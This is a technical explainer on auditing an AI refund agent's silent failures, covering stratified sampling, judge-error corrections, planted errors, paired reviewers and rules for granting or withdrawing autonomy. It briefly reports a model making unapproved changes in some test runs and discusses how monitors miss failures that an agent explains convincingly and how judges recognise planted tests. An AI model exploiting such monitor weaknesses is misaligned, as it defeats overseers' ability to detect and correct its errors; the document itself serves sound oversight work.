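The shop can estimate silent failures more precisely with the same number of audits by dividing the unflagged runs into groups with different risks, called strata. Suppose 7,723 unflagged runs are simple refunds with 40 silent failures, and 1,785 are complicated refunds with 60. A simple random sample of 300 would include about 56 complicated refunds. Neyman allocation instead gives each group a share of the audits in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. Here it assigns 110 audits to complicated refunds and 190 to simple ones.

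If the auditors find 4 failures among the 110 and 1 among the 190, the estimate is:

4 × (1,785 / 110) + 1 × (7,723 / 190) ≈ 65 + 41 = 106 silent failures

Treating the 300 runs as one random sample would give an estimate of 5 / 300 of 9,508, or 158. That estimate would be biased because complicated refunds are over-represented in the sample. The weights correct for this, as long as every run had a known chance of selection.

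The improvement in precision is modest. In this example, the standard error falls by about 10%, which would save around 55 of the 300 audits. The shop also has to guess each group's failure rate before it can allocate the audits. When Tang and colleagues estimated these rates from a pilot sample, the error in their simulations fell by about 4% where risk scores strongly predicted the misses. They found no consistent gain on the breast cancer data.

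The stronger reason for using strata is that some failures do more harm than others. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, such as one large enough to distort the accounts by itself, and to sample the rest. The refund shop could likewise audit every refund above $500 and sample the smaller ones.

Auditors can also follow up anything that looks suspicious, but should keep those results separate from the random sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends giving auditors wide discretion while choosing some audits at random or by strata, so that trends remain meaningful. It calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% of audited items fail. Among the refund agent's unflagged runs, 17 random audits would find a failure only about 16% of the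 time, so following up warning signs becomes more useful when failures are rare.

### Evidence that arrives later

The shop discovers some silent failures without an audit. Its accountants compare its books with the payment company's records at the end of the month, and customers complain or dispute a charge. Each source can reveal only certain failures.

| Evidence | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
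|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the books with payment records | End of the month | A refund recorded but never paid, or paid twice | A wrong amount that appears in both records |
| Complaints and card disputes | Days to months later | A refund that was too small or never arrived | An overpayment the customer keeps, or a loss the customer hasn't noticed |
| Counting returned stock | The next stock count | A refund for goods that never came back | A wrong refund for goods that did |

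None of these would normally reveal that the agent skipped an identity check or sent one customer's address to another, so they give only a minimum number of silent failures. But they can expose a bad audit. If 299 clean audits put the upper limit at 95 silent failures for the month and complaints later confirm 120, the auditors probably missed failures or the sample wasn't random.

Late evidence also takes time to accumulate. In the breast cancer data, reviewers found a recurrence in 4.3% of patients within three years and 9.5% within five, although the five-year group was smaller and may have differed in other ways. Tang and colleagues counted patients as free of recurrence only if their records covered the whole period. The shop should likewise assign each complaint to the month of the original refund and not treat a recent month as free of failures while disputes could still arrive.

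An audit will also miss any failure that isn't on the list the shop samples from. PCAOB notes that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. To look for sales that a company never recorded, they can start from its shipping documents. Similarly, a sample of completed payments would never include a refund that the agent failed to send. A sample of runs could include that failure, but not a request that got lost before any run began. To find lost requests, the shop has to start from customers' messages and the parcels they returned.

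### Faults confined to rare conditions

A random sample can easily miss a fault that affects only a few runs. Suppose ten customers a month pay in Japanese yen, and the agent silently gets all ten refunds wrong. An audit of 299 unflagged runs would miss all ten about 73% of the time.

The bound would still be valid, because ten failures are only about 0.1% of unflagged runs. But if a sale in Japan brought in 500 orders in yen, the same fault would cost about $100,000.

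Treating yen refunds as a separate stratum solves this problem. The shop could audit all ten for about $50 and would find the fault at once. One audit per condition is not enough, though, because an agent may fail only some of the time. In Khurdi's tests, no model caused damage on every run of any task. Claude Opus 4.6 made the unapproved change in 5 of 32 runs, so a single audit would have missed the problem 84% of the time. Auditing 18 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

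Bounding the failure rate separately for many groups takes a large number of audits. Suppose the shop wants a 1% bound for each of 20 groups. If every group were exactly at the limit and the shop tested each at 95% confidence, there would be a 64% chance that at least one wrongly passed. Keeping that chance below 5% takes about 597 clean audits per group, or nearly 12,000 in all, which is more than the agent's unflagged runs in a month. The shop would have to accept looser limits for most groups and keep strict limits for those where a failure would do the most harm.

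Behera and Payal had the same difficulty when they gave their monitor fresh outcomes for each group. They varied how rare the affected group was, how far its harm rate was from the limit, and whether half of the outcomes were missing. The monitor could reliably tell safe updates from harmful ones within 20,000 observations in only 4 of the 18 combinations, and in the others it often couldn't reach a decision. Its bounds are cautious because they stay valid however often the operator checks them, so a test with a fixed sample size might need less data.

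Strata also cover only the conditions someone has thought to list. Behera and Payal's monitor blocks an update if a listed group has no data, but it can't detect that a group is missing from the list. The shop can extend its list by looking for what past failures had in common, and can keep a general random sample for everything else. But no sample of past runs will include a condition that hasn't occurred yet, such as the first refund under a new tax rule, so the shop has to create such cases and test the agent on them before they arise with customers.

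## Estimating missed failures from imperfect judges, planted errors and paired reviewers

Random audits are expensive because most of them find nothing. The refund shop's monitor already sorts all 10,000 runs a month into flagged and unflagged. If the shop knows how often the monitor is wrong, it can estimate the number of failures from the flags. To measure the monitor's errors, the shop usually needs labelled runs, which are runs whose true outcome an auditor has established. It can also plant errors or compare what two reviewers find.

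### Working back from flags to failures

The flagged share is pr + (1 − p)f, where p is the failure rate, r the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. Solving for p gives:

p = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The numerator removes the flags that the monitor would raise even if the agent never failed. The denominator is the amount by which the flagged share rises when the failure rate goes from 0 to 100%. For the refund agent:

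(0.0492 − 0.02) / (0.75 − 0.02) = 0.0292 / 0.73 = 4%

The monitor misses a quarter of these failures, so the silent failure rate is 1%.

The estimate depends on both error rates, but much more on the false-alarm rate than on the catch rate. If the true false-alarm rate were 1%, the same flags would give a failure rate of 5.3%, and if it were 3%, they would give 2.7%. At 5%, the formula gives a negative failure rate, which is impossible. If the catch rate were 65% instead of 75%, the estimated failure rate would be 4.6%. For the refund agent, an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate 24 times as much as the same error in the catch rate, because good runs outnumber failures 24 to 1. Shen and colleagues derive the same ratio for their own method and conclude that getting the false-alarm rate right matters more when failures are rare.

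The catch rate matters more for silent failures because it enters the calculation twice. If the monitor catches 65% of failures, the estimated failure rate is higher and the monitor misses a larger share of those failures, so the estimated silent failure rate rises from 1% to 1.6%.

### Judges that are close to chance or never flag

The difference r − f is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags failures no more often than good runs. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. The refund monitor has a J of 0.73, so an error of half a percentage point in its flagged share changes the estimate by about 0.7 percentage points. For a judge that flags 25% of failures and 20% of good runs, J is 0.05, and the same error changes the estimate by 10 percentage points.

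The formula cannot estimate missed failures if the judge never flags anything. The flagged share is then zero, so the estimate is −f / (r − f), which is zero or negative however often the agent fails. Zhang and colleagues applied the correction to their ordering agent's gate, which had flagged nothing, and got an estimate of no defects, although people had confirmed 23.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated what share of conversations would be defective if a gate with a similar catch rate, 20%, flagged 10% of all conversations. Half would be defective if the gate raised no false alarms, but a third if it wrongly flagged 5% of good conversations. They treat these results as order-of-magnitude estimates because they had not measured the gate's false-alarm rate and their catch rate counted types of problem rather than conversations.

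### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also combines a judge's verdicts with a small labelled sample. It calculates the failure rate based on the judge's verdicts for all runs, then corrects it by subtracting the difference between the judged and true failure rates in the sample. It doesn't estimate the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

Suppose the shop audits 1,000 runs chosen at random from all 10,000. An average sample of that size would contain 40 failures and about 49 flags, but this one happens to contain 45 failures and 52 flags. The sample alone gives a failure rate of 4.5%. The monitor flagged 5.2% of the sample but only 4.92% of all runs, which suggests that the sample has a slightly higher share of failures than the full set. In the sample, flags exceeded failures by 0.7 percentage points. Subtracting this from 4.92% gives an estimate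 of 4.22%.

This works even if the judge is biased, because the audit measures the bias. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the judge's verdicts must not depend on the audited sample. If the shop had tuned its judge on those 1,000 runs, the judge would make fewer mistakes there than elsewhere and the correction would be too small.

The basic method treats every extra flag as an extra failure. But only 61% of the refund monitor's flags are real failures, and about 1% of its unflagged runs are failures too, so one more flag means about 0.6 more failures. A refined version, PPI++, includes this factor as λ:

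estimate = failure rate in the audit + λ × (flagged share of all runs − flagged share in the audit)

With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 4.5% − 0.6 × 0.28%, or about 4.33%. If the judge is no better than chance, the best λ is zero and the estimate is the audited failure rate, so using a poor judge wastes some computing but does not make the estimate worse.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that using a judge's verdicts reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the verdicts explain. For the refund monitor, R² is about 0.44, so 560 audits combined with the monitor's flags give about as precise an estimate as 1,000 audits alone.

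When flags are yes or no, PPI++ with the best λ gives practically the same estimate as weighting the audited flagged and unflagged runs by the size of each group. A team that already reviews every flagged run and audits a random sample of unflagged runs therefore gains little from PPI++.

### What the 2026 comparisons found

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods mathematically, in simulations and on real data. It proves that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction when both use the same labels, unless the judge is perfect. The table uses the paper's formulas to give the standard error of the refund agent's estimated 4% failure rate, with 1,000 random audits and 9,000 further runs graded only by the judge.

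| Method | Refund monitor (catches 75%, 2% false alarms) | Judge near chance (catches 25%, 20% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Audits alone | 0.62 points | 0.62 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.77 points | 27 points |
| PPI | 0.59 points | 1.5 points |
| PPI++ | 0.48 points | 0.62 points |

With the refund monitor, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the monitor would. Basic PPI slightly reduces the standard error with this monitor but more than doubles it with the weak judge. The claim that poor predictions do no harm therefore holds only for the refined version of PPI.

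In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++ when the judge was right 60% of the time. They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models, and had two AI judges pick winners in the same comparisons. With human votes for a tenth of the comparisons, the 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. For some pairs of models, intervals based on the judges' uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate. None of these tests involved an event rarer than 10%, so they don't show how the methods perform at a 4% failure rate.

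The main advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that an operator may be able to reuse its labels when the agent changes, because they describe the judge. PPI++ generally needs new labels for each version of the agent. Reuse is safe only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on the new agent's work, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reuse can go badly wrong. An AI judge marked two AI models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of academic test questions. The judge's J was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other.

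The model that was harder to judge was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared labels increased the error, putting the model 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put it ahead but overstated the lead at about 15 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and checking whether the values differ. Sharing one correction across models can mislead even when their J values are similar. On the mathematics questions, the difference in J was within the margin of error, yet the shared correction showed a gap of almost 9 points between two models that were practically equal.

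The refund shop could run into this after an update. If the new agent failed in 6.1% of runs and worded its reports more convincingly, the monitor might catch only half of its failures. The monitor would still flag about 4.92% of runs, and the old correction would still give a failure rate of 4%, even though silent failures had tripled.

When labels are scarce, a method by Shen and colleagues can be more accurate than PPI++. It estimates the failure rate, catch rate and false-alarm rate together, and restricts the judge's two error rates to ranges that the labelled data make plausible. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, and by up to about 30% when the researchers also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few labels. However, the estimates have some bias if the ranges are wrong. With fixed error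 rates, the case that Shen and colleagues analysed mathematically, more data does not remove that bias, so the unrestricted methods eventually do better.

All of these methods are less reliable when failures are rare. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses predictions to choose what to label next, reports "severe undercoverage" in a test on rare events, meaning that its intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have. The shop could have a similar problem if it audited 100 unflagged runs, because it would have about a 35% chance of finding no silent failures. The usual formula would then give a silent failure rate of zero with no uncertainty, whereas the exact binomial bound would still allow a rate of up to about 3% among unflagged runs. The shop should use the exact bound whenever an audit finds only a few failures.

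### The "Noisy but Valid" test

An operator may need only a yes or no answer, such as whether the failure rate is below 5%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the Rogan-Gladen equation into a test of this kind. An agent that failed in exactly 5% of runs would produce a flagged share of:

0.02 + (0.75 − 0.02) × 0.05 = 5.65%

The refund agent's flagged share is 4.92%, which looks low enough. But the shop has only estimated the monitor's error rates, so the test lowers the cut-off to allow for chance. Let α be the limit of 5%, let α′ be the converted limit of 5.65%, and let n be the number of judged runs. The shop has n₁ labelled failures and n₀ labelled good runs. The cut-off is:

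α′ − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α²r(1 − r)/n₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/n₀]

The multiplier 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly passing an agent to about 5%. The terms under the root represent uncertainty in the flagged share, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. With 10,000 judged runs, 200 labelled failures and 200 labelled good runs, they are 0.0000053, 0.0000023 and 0.0000884. The root of their sum is 0.98%. The cut-off is therefore 5.65% − 1.645 × 0.98%, or about 4.0%, and the refund agent, at 4.92%, does not pass.

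Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate accounts for 92% of the total, partly because the formula weights that rate by 0.95, the share of good runs at the limit, and the catch rate by only 0.05. Also, 200 good runs contain only about four false alarms, too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 3%. More judged runs or labelled failures would hardly help. Even with unlimited judged runs, the cut-off would be 4.1%.

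| Labelled good runs | Cut-off for the flagged share | Does 4.92% pass? | Chance that an agent with a 4% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.0% | No | 18% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | No | 42% |
| 5,000 | 5.1% | Yes | 71% |

Labelling 5,000 good runs would cost at least $25,000 at $5 each. If the labelled runs were a random sample of the agent's work, the shop wouldn't need the judge. To find 200 failures in a random sample, it would have to audit about 5,000 runs, and counting the failures among them would have about a 96% chance of showing that the rate is below 5%.

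Feng and colleagues give a condition under which their test beats counting the labelled failures directly. The refund monitor doesn't meet it at a 5% limit and a true failure rate of 4%. With the same catch rate, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate below about 1%. The test is more useful when the shop already has labels from past work, but it then depends on the monitor's error rates not having changed.

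Reviewing the flags takes less work than other ways of dealing with the uncertainty about false alarms. The refund shop can divide its 300 confirmed failures by the catch rate to estimate the total number of failures, 300 / 0.75 = 400, without estimating the false-alarm rate. With the catch rate estimated from 200 labelled failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.5%, below the limit. This assumes that the reviewers judge the flags correctly.

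In Feng and colleagues' experiments, versions of PPI usually identified good models more often than their own test did. They accept this loss because their test shows how good the judge is and what would improve it. No practical method matched an ideal test that used the judge's true error rates. They also found that changing the judge's prompts changed both error rates, so the shop should measure both again after editing a prompt.

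They present the limit on wrong passes as a guarantee for samples of any size, but their theorem includes an extra error that disappears only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for rare failures and suggest exact bounds for those.

### Planted errors

Finding 200 real failures takes thousands of audits, but the shop can create 200 artificial ones in a few days. It copies past runs into a test system, adds a known error to each (such as a $400 refund where $40 was due), and counts how many the monitor flags.

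If the monitor catches 150 of 200 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 81%. At that rate, the 300 confirmed failures imply about 100 silent failures a month, or between 70 and 135 across the interval. A smaller test would give a much wider interval, from 51% to 91% if the monitor caught 15 of 20 planted errors.

The calculation assumes that the monitor catches real failures as often as planted ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested this with 12 AI models that reviewed code for computer chips. The real bugs were mistakes a language model had made while writing the code, and the planted ones were made by changing a single operator in correct code for the same designs. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. A swapped operator may be easier to notice than a mistake in code that a model generated to look right. An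 agent's failures also tend to come with plausible explanations, so a planted error should include the report the agent would have written.

Planting bugs also added no new information about false alarms, because both tests used the same correct code. The reviewers rejected that code 21% to 22% of the time.

Software testers have argued for years about how well planted faults represent real ones. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) replaced the standard faults in a public repository because the researchers considered them too easy to find. Tests found 60% of them on average. Planted faults can also be too hard to find. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) describes earlier work in which hand-planted faults made tests look worse than they were, while carefully selected mutants, which are small automatic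 changes to a program, gave a better indication of the tests' quality. The 2018 paper also cites a study that reached the opposite conclusion about mutants.

The form of the faults may explain some of the disagreement. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) cites findings that 73% of real faults were linked to some mutant, but also that most real faults involved several places in the code, whereas an ordinary mutant changes only one. For refunds, a complex fault might be a wrong price that affects the amount paid, the email and the accounts. A planted error that changed only the amount would conflict with the email and the accounts, and the monitor could detect that mismatch.

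A reviewer's overall catch rate can also depend heavily on which types of error researchers plant. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and measured the share that AI reviewers caught. Catch rates ranged from under 3% for the weakest systems to 72% for Claude Opus 4.7 in its best test. In one set of tests, GPT-5.5 caught 22% of one type of error and 80% of another.

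Suppose the refund shop plants 100 wrong amounts and 100 skipped identity checks, and the monitor catches 95 of the first and 55 of the second. The overall catch rate is 75%. But if skipped checks make up 80% of real failures, the monitor catches only 63% of all real failures. The shop can correct for this difference by dividing the confirmed failures of each type by the catch rate for that type, but it has no catch rate for types it didn't think to plant.

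Even a small test can expose a useless checker. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) planted errors in information taken from published studies and asked a language model to check it. The model caught 1 of 10 wrong publication dates and 1 of 4 random passages of text. It also approved all 40 cells placed in the wrong row or column. For two of the random passages, it cited a page of the original study as the source.

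### Keeping the tests hidden

A planted error measures ordinary performance only if reviewers and judges can't tell that it is a test. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) found that telling GPT-5.4 how many errors a text contained raised its score for reporting the right number from 0.58 to 0.99 out of 1, while its score for identifying the right errors stayed at 0.20. If the shop's prompt said that a batch contained 20 planted errors, a judge might flag 20 runs without having found the errors.

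Airports have long tested baggage screeners with planted threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts pre-recorded images of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get little practice. Many countries require the system, and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats. Some images look unrealistic because of visual flaws or implausible contents. A screener who learned to recognise the flaws could score well and still miss a real weapon.

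*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends judging each screener on combined results from many images, drawn from a large library that represents the items screeners have to find. An image's difficulty depends on the item, its angle, how much other objects cover it and how cluttered the bag is. Refund failures also vary in how hard they are to notice. For example, a $5 overpayment in a long conversation about three orders is harder to notice than a $360 one in a short conversation.

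Frequent planted errors can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. People miss more failures when failures are rare, so planting extra ones may make reviewers more alert. This helps while the planting continues, but the measured catch rate won't apply once it stops.

### Comparing what two reviewers find

Capture-recapture estimates missed failures without planted errors or a known catch rate. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and checking how many marked ones appear in a second catch. To apply the method to failures, two reviewers examine the same runs separately and compare their findings.

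Suppose that one reviewer finds 60 failures, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 30 of the first one's 60, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If the 50 failures that the second reviewer found are half of the total, there are 100. With a and b as the numbers that each reviewer found and c as the number in common:

estimated total = ab / c = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

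Together the reviewers found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different failures, so they missed an estimated 20. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) traces this use of the formula to the mathematician George Pólya, who suggested it in 1975 for estimating how many errors two proofreaders had missed in a text. The standard error of this estimate is about 8, so the reviewers could have missed only a few failures or more than 30.

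The formula assumes that each reviewer is equally likely to find a failure whether or not the other finds it. This assumption is false when there are failures that neither reviewer can find. Suppose there are 140 failures, and both reviewers miss 40 of them because they rely on an order system that lists the wrong price. Of the other 100, they again find 60 and 50, with 30 in common. The formula still estimates 100 failures, 20 of them missed. The reviewers have actually missed 60, but no one could tell this from their two lists.

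The same error arises when some failures are merely harder to find. Suppose there are 100 failures, half of them easy to find and half hard, and each reviewer finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 50, with about 41 in common, so the formula gives a total of 61. Together the reviewers have found 59, so the formula implies that they missed about two failures, when they actually missed 41. High agreement between reviewers can therefore mean either that both are thorough or that both find only the obvious failures.

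The two people who labelled the ordering agent's conversations agreed in this way. They marked 15 and 9 conversations as defective, with 8 in common, so the formula estimates a total of about 17 defective conversations, and they had already marked 16 between them. But both read only the transcripts, so the estimate leaves out any defect that a transcript doesn't reveal.

Reviewers with different strengths make the estimate too high. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of scientific papers mostly commented on different paragraphs. If two reviewers of refunds specialised similarly and shared only 10 findings instead of 30, the formula would estimate 300 failures. False alarms also inflate the total, because two reviewers rarely raise the same one. The shop therefore has to confirm each finding before it compares the lists.

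Choosing runs at random solves much of this problem, because a random draw is no more likely to pick a failure that the monitor flagged than one that it missed. The monitor can serve as one reviewer and an audit of a random sample of all runs as the other. Suppose the audit covers 1,000 runs and finds 40 failures, of which the monitor had flagged 30. If the monitor has 300 confirmed failures for the whole month, the estimated total is 300 × 40 / 30 = 400. This estimate is still too low if the auditors overlook the same failures as the monitor.

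### Choosing a method

The refund shop gets the most reliable estimate by reviewing every flagged run and auditing a random sample of unflagged runs. Planted errors also help because the shop can repeat them every week and test rare conditions on demand. If the estimated catch rate is 75% from planted errors but 50% from audits, the planted errors are probably too easy to catch.

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | How it tends to go wrong |
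|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | The flagged share, and the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate | Both error rates still hold for the current agent | Too low if the catch rate has fallen, too high if false alarms have increased, and unstable near chance |
| PPI and PPI++ | The judge's verdict on every run and a random audit | The operator didn't tune the judge on the audited runs | No consistent direction, but intervals can be too narrow when the audit finds few failures |
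| Restricted estimate by Shen and colleagues | The same data as PPI | The plausible ranges contain the judge's true error rates | Too high or too low, depending on which range is wrong |
| Test by Feng and colleagues | The flagged share, labelled failures and labelled good runs | Both error rates still hold for the current agent | Fails good agents when few good runs have labels, and passes bad ones if the catch rate has fallen |
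| Planted errors | A set of realistic errors and a count of confirmed failures | Planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, and nobody recognises them | Too few silent failures if the planted errors are easy or recognisable, too many if they are unusually hard |
| Capture-recapture | Confirmed findings from two separate reviewers | One reviewer's success with a failure says nothing about the other's | Too low with shared blind spots, too high if the reviewers specialise |

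## Rules for granting, limiting and withdrawing an agent's autonomy

After estimating both failure rates, an operator still has to decide what the agent may do alone. The operator should write the rules for that decision before the results arrive, because a manager who sees that an agent nearly passed will be tempted to move the limit. The rules need to cover which actions the agent may take, how often each may fail, what evidence would justify more autonomy, and what would cause the operator to withdraw it.

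### Sorting actions by reversibility and harm

Limits on an agent should vary by action, because a single limit would treat a wrong refund and a disclosed home address alike. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes tighter control over irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or emailing an outsider, than over actions like drafting an email. An agent could have standing permission for routine, reversible work, but permission for high-stakes work would last only as long as the task and sometimes require a person's approval.

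The refund shop might sort its agent's actions like this:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Surfaced limit | Silent limit | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a refund | Often, at a cost | 5% of runs | 2% of runs | Acts alone if the evidence supports both limits |
| Emailing personal details | No | 0.1% of runs | 0.01% of runs | Can only fill in a fixed template |
| Exporting or deleting customer records | No | None | None | Has no tool for it |

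The refund limits come from the break-even rule. An agent that reached both limits would still leave the shop about $1.40 better off per run. When the shop can't undo an action, an alarm counts only if it stops the action, so surfaced failures of this kind are blocked attempts.

The shop would need about 30,000 clean audits, costing at least $150,000, to show that silent disclosures happen in fewer than 0.01% of runs. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that when failures are rare and severe, a deployment may never produce enough runs to justify wider autonomy, even with a clean record. The shop therefore restricts the tool with a template that takes the address from the customer's own order.

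Utah's regulators sorted actions in a similar way for a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the system may renew about 190 common drugs, but no controlled substances, injectables or drugs that require routine laboratory tests. The memorandum proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. For three drugs that reduce blood clotting, it proposes screening questions before every refill, a 30-day first supply, a physician visit at about day 90 and physician reviews twice a year after that.

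### The refund agent's result

The shop treats the month's 10,000 runs as a trial. Reviewers confirmed 300 surfaced failures, which gives an upper bound of 3.3% on the surfaced failure rate, or about 3.6% if failures cluster. Both bounds are below the 5% limit for surfaced failures, so the agent meets that limit.

The shop also audited 299 unflagged runs and found three silent failures. The best estimate is 95 silent failures a month, below the limit of 200. But the upper bound is about 245, or 2.45% of runs, so the agent does not meet the limit.

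The audit was too small to settle the question. With 299 audits and a 2% limit, the possible results are:

| Failures found | What the audit supports | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The silent failure rate is below 2% | Grants the authority |
| 3 to 11 | The rate could be above or below 2% | Keeps the present scope and gathers more evidence |
| 12 or more | The rate is above 2% | Withdraws the authority |

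The refund agent's true silent failure rate was 1%, which gave it only a 39% chance of passing this audit. It would have passed if the audit had compared the point estimate with the limit, but so would many agents whose true rate is too high.

The right response to an undecided audit depends on the possible harm. If the agent might be disclosing addresses, the shop should withhold permission until it has evidence. With refunds, even 245 silent failures would leave a gain of about $7,000 for the month, so the shop can afford to let the agent continue another month. The shop also decides in advance that two undecided audits in a row count as a failure, because otherwise an operator could keep an agent running indefinitely by never auditing enough.

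### More audits, a balance check or a cap

The shop has three ways to respond. One is to audit 1,000 new runs, which would cost at least $5,000. The shop would allow 12 failures instead of the 13 it could allow in a single test of that size, because this would be the agent's second attempt. An agent with a failure rate exactly at the limit would then have about a 2% chance of passing, and the refund agent would have a 74% chance. The audits would improve the evidence but wouldn't prevent any failures.

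Checking the final account balance would prevent some silent failures. Before each payment goes out, a program would compare the payment company's record of what the customer had paid and received with what the balance should be after the return. If this caught 60 of the 100 monthly silent failures, each of those would cost $10 instead of $200, saving $11,400 a month before the cost of the check. The remaining 40 would include skipped identity checks and disclosed addresses, which don't affect the balance.

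The shop could also cap the size of refunds the agent can issue without approval. Tomašev and colleagues suggest caps on transaction value for agents that have not yet earned much trust. Suppose the shop issues 500 refunds above $100 each month, and 10 of them are silent failures that cost $1,000 each, which is half of the month's silent losses. Having a person approve those 500 refunds would cost $2,500. If the approvers caught every failure, the shop would gain about $7,400 a month. If they caught 39%, as in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, it would gain about $1,400.

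| Remedy | Cost in the first month | Silent failures a month | Chance of passing the next audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new audits | At least $5,000 | 100 | 74% |
| Balance check, then 299 audits | At least $1,500, plus the check | 40 | 87% |
| $100 cap, then 299 audits | At least $4,000 | 90 | 43% |

The cap barely changes the number of silent failures, so it hardly helps the agent pass, but it does limit the largest single payment the agent can get wrong. The 90 remaining failures would cost an average of $111 each. That could justify a higher limit on silent failures, but only if the shop's written rules already tied the limit to the cost of a failure. The shop also needs a cap on the daily total, because a limit of $100 per refund would not stop forty wrong refunds of $90.

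The shop decides to build the balance check and impose both caps. The agent can keep paying refunds of up to $100 without approval, but people must approve larger ones. Next month, the shop will audit another 299 unflagged runs to decide whether the agent keeps that authority.

### Error budgets that miss silent failures

An operator also needs a rule for the months between such decisions. It could adapt one from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Engineers set a service-level objective, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, which allows 1,000 failures in a million requests. While budget remains, the team can release new features. Once it is gone, the team stops releasing them and works on reliability.

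*The CASE Framework* (2026) ties an agent's autonomy to its error budget. Invented actions, policy breaches and cost overruns count against the budget, as do ordinary failures. The operator widens the agent's scope while plenty of the budget remains, moves work back to human review as the budget runs down, and stops all expansion when it is used up.

The weakness is that a policy breach uses up the budget only if someone detects it. The refund agent's limits allow 500 surfaced failures at $10 each and 200 silent ones at $200 each, for a monthly budget of $45,000. How much of that the agent has spent depends on what the shop counts:

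| Failures counted | Amount spent | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed alarms only | $3,000 | 7% |
| Alarms plus the audit's best estimate of silent failures | $22,000 | 49% |
| Alarms plus the audit's upper bound | $52,000 | 116% |

As with Bajaj's limit, a worse monitor would make the alarm-only budget look better. At a catch rate of 10%, the budget would show $400 spent, less than 1%, while the true loss was $72,400. The shop would then widen the agent's autonomy in a month when failures cost more than the $60,000 the agent saved.

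The shop can prevent this by counting silent failures against the budget at the upper bound of the audit's estimate. More audits would then reduce the amount counted, which gives managers a reason to pay for them. If the audits lapse, the shop should stop widening the agent's autonomy, whatever the alarms show.

### Autonomy budgets and minimum checks

Failures are not the only thing an operator has to ration. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, proposes an "autonomy budget" for software agents, which covers money, risk and human attention. The operator would choose the plan with the highest value of:

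E(V) − λC − μE(L) − νH

Here E(V) is the expected value of work that passes every required check, C is the money and computing used, E(L) is the expected loss from failures, and H is the expected human attention. The organisation chooses the weights λ, μ and ν.

A shop may have the money for a plan but not enough reviewer time. With 1,000 audits a month, the shop's reviewers would handle 1,492 cases, including the 492 flags. With the $100 cap and 299 audits, they would handle 1,291. If they have time for only 1,300, they can't carry out the plan with 1,000 audits. If C already includes the reviewers' wages, ν should reflect only how scarce their time is, or the formula counts their wages twice.

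The formula also averages losses, so a large enough saving could outweigh a small chance of disaster. Bhati therefore puts mandatory security, policy and service constraints outside the trade-off. Each class of change also has required checks, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The operator multiplies the scores, so a single failure makes the product zero. Bhati presents these ideas as proposals that still need testing.

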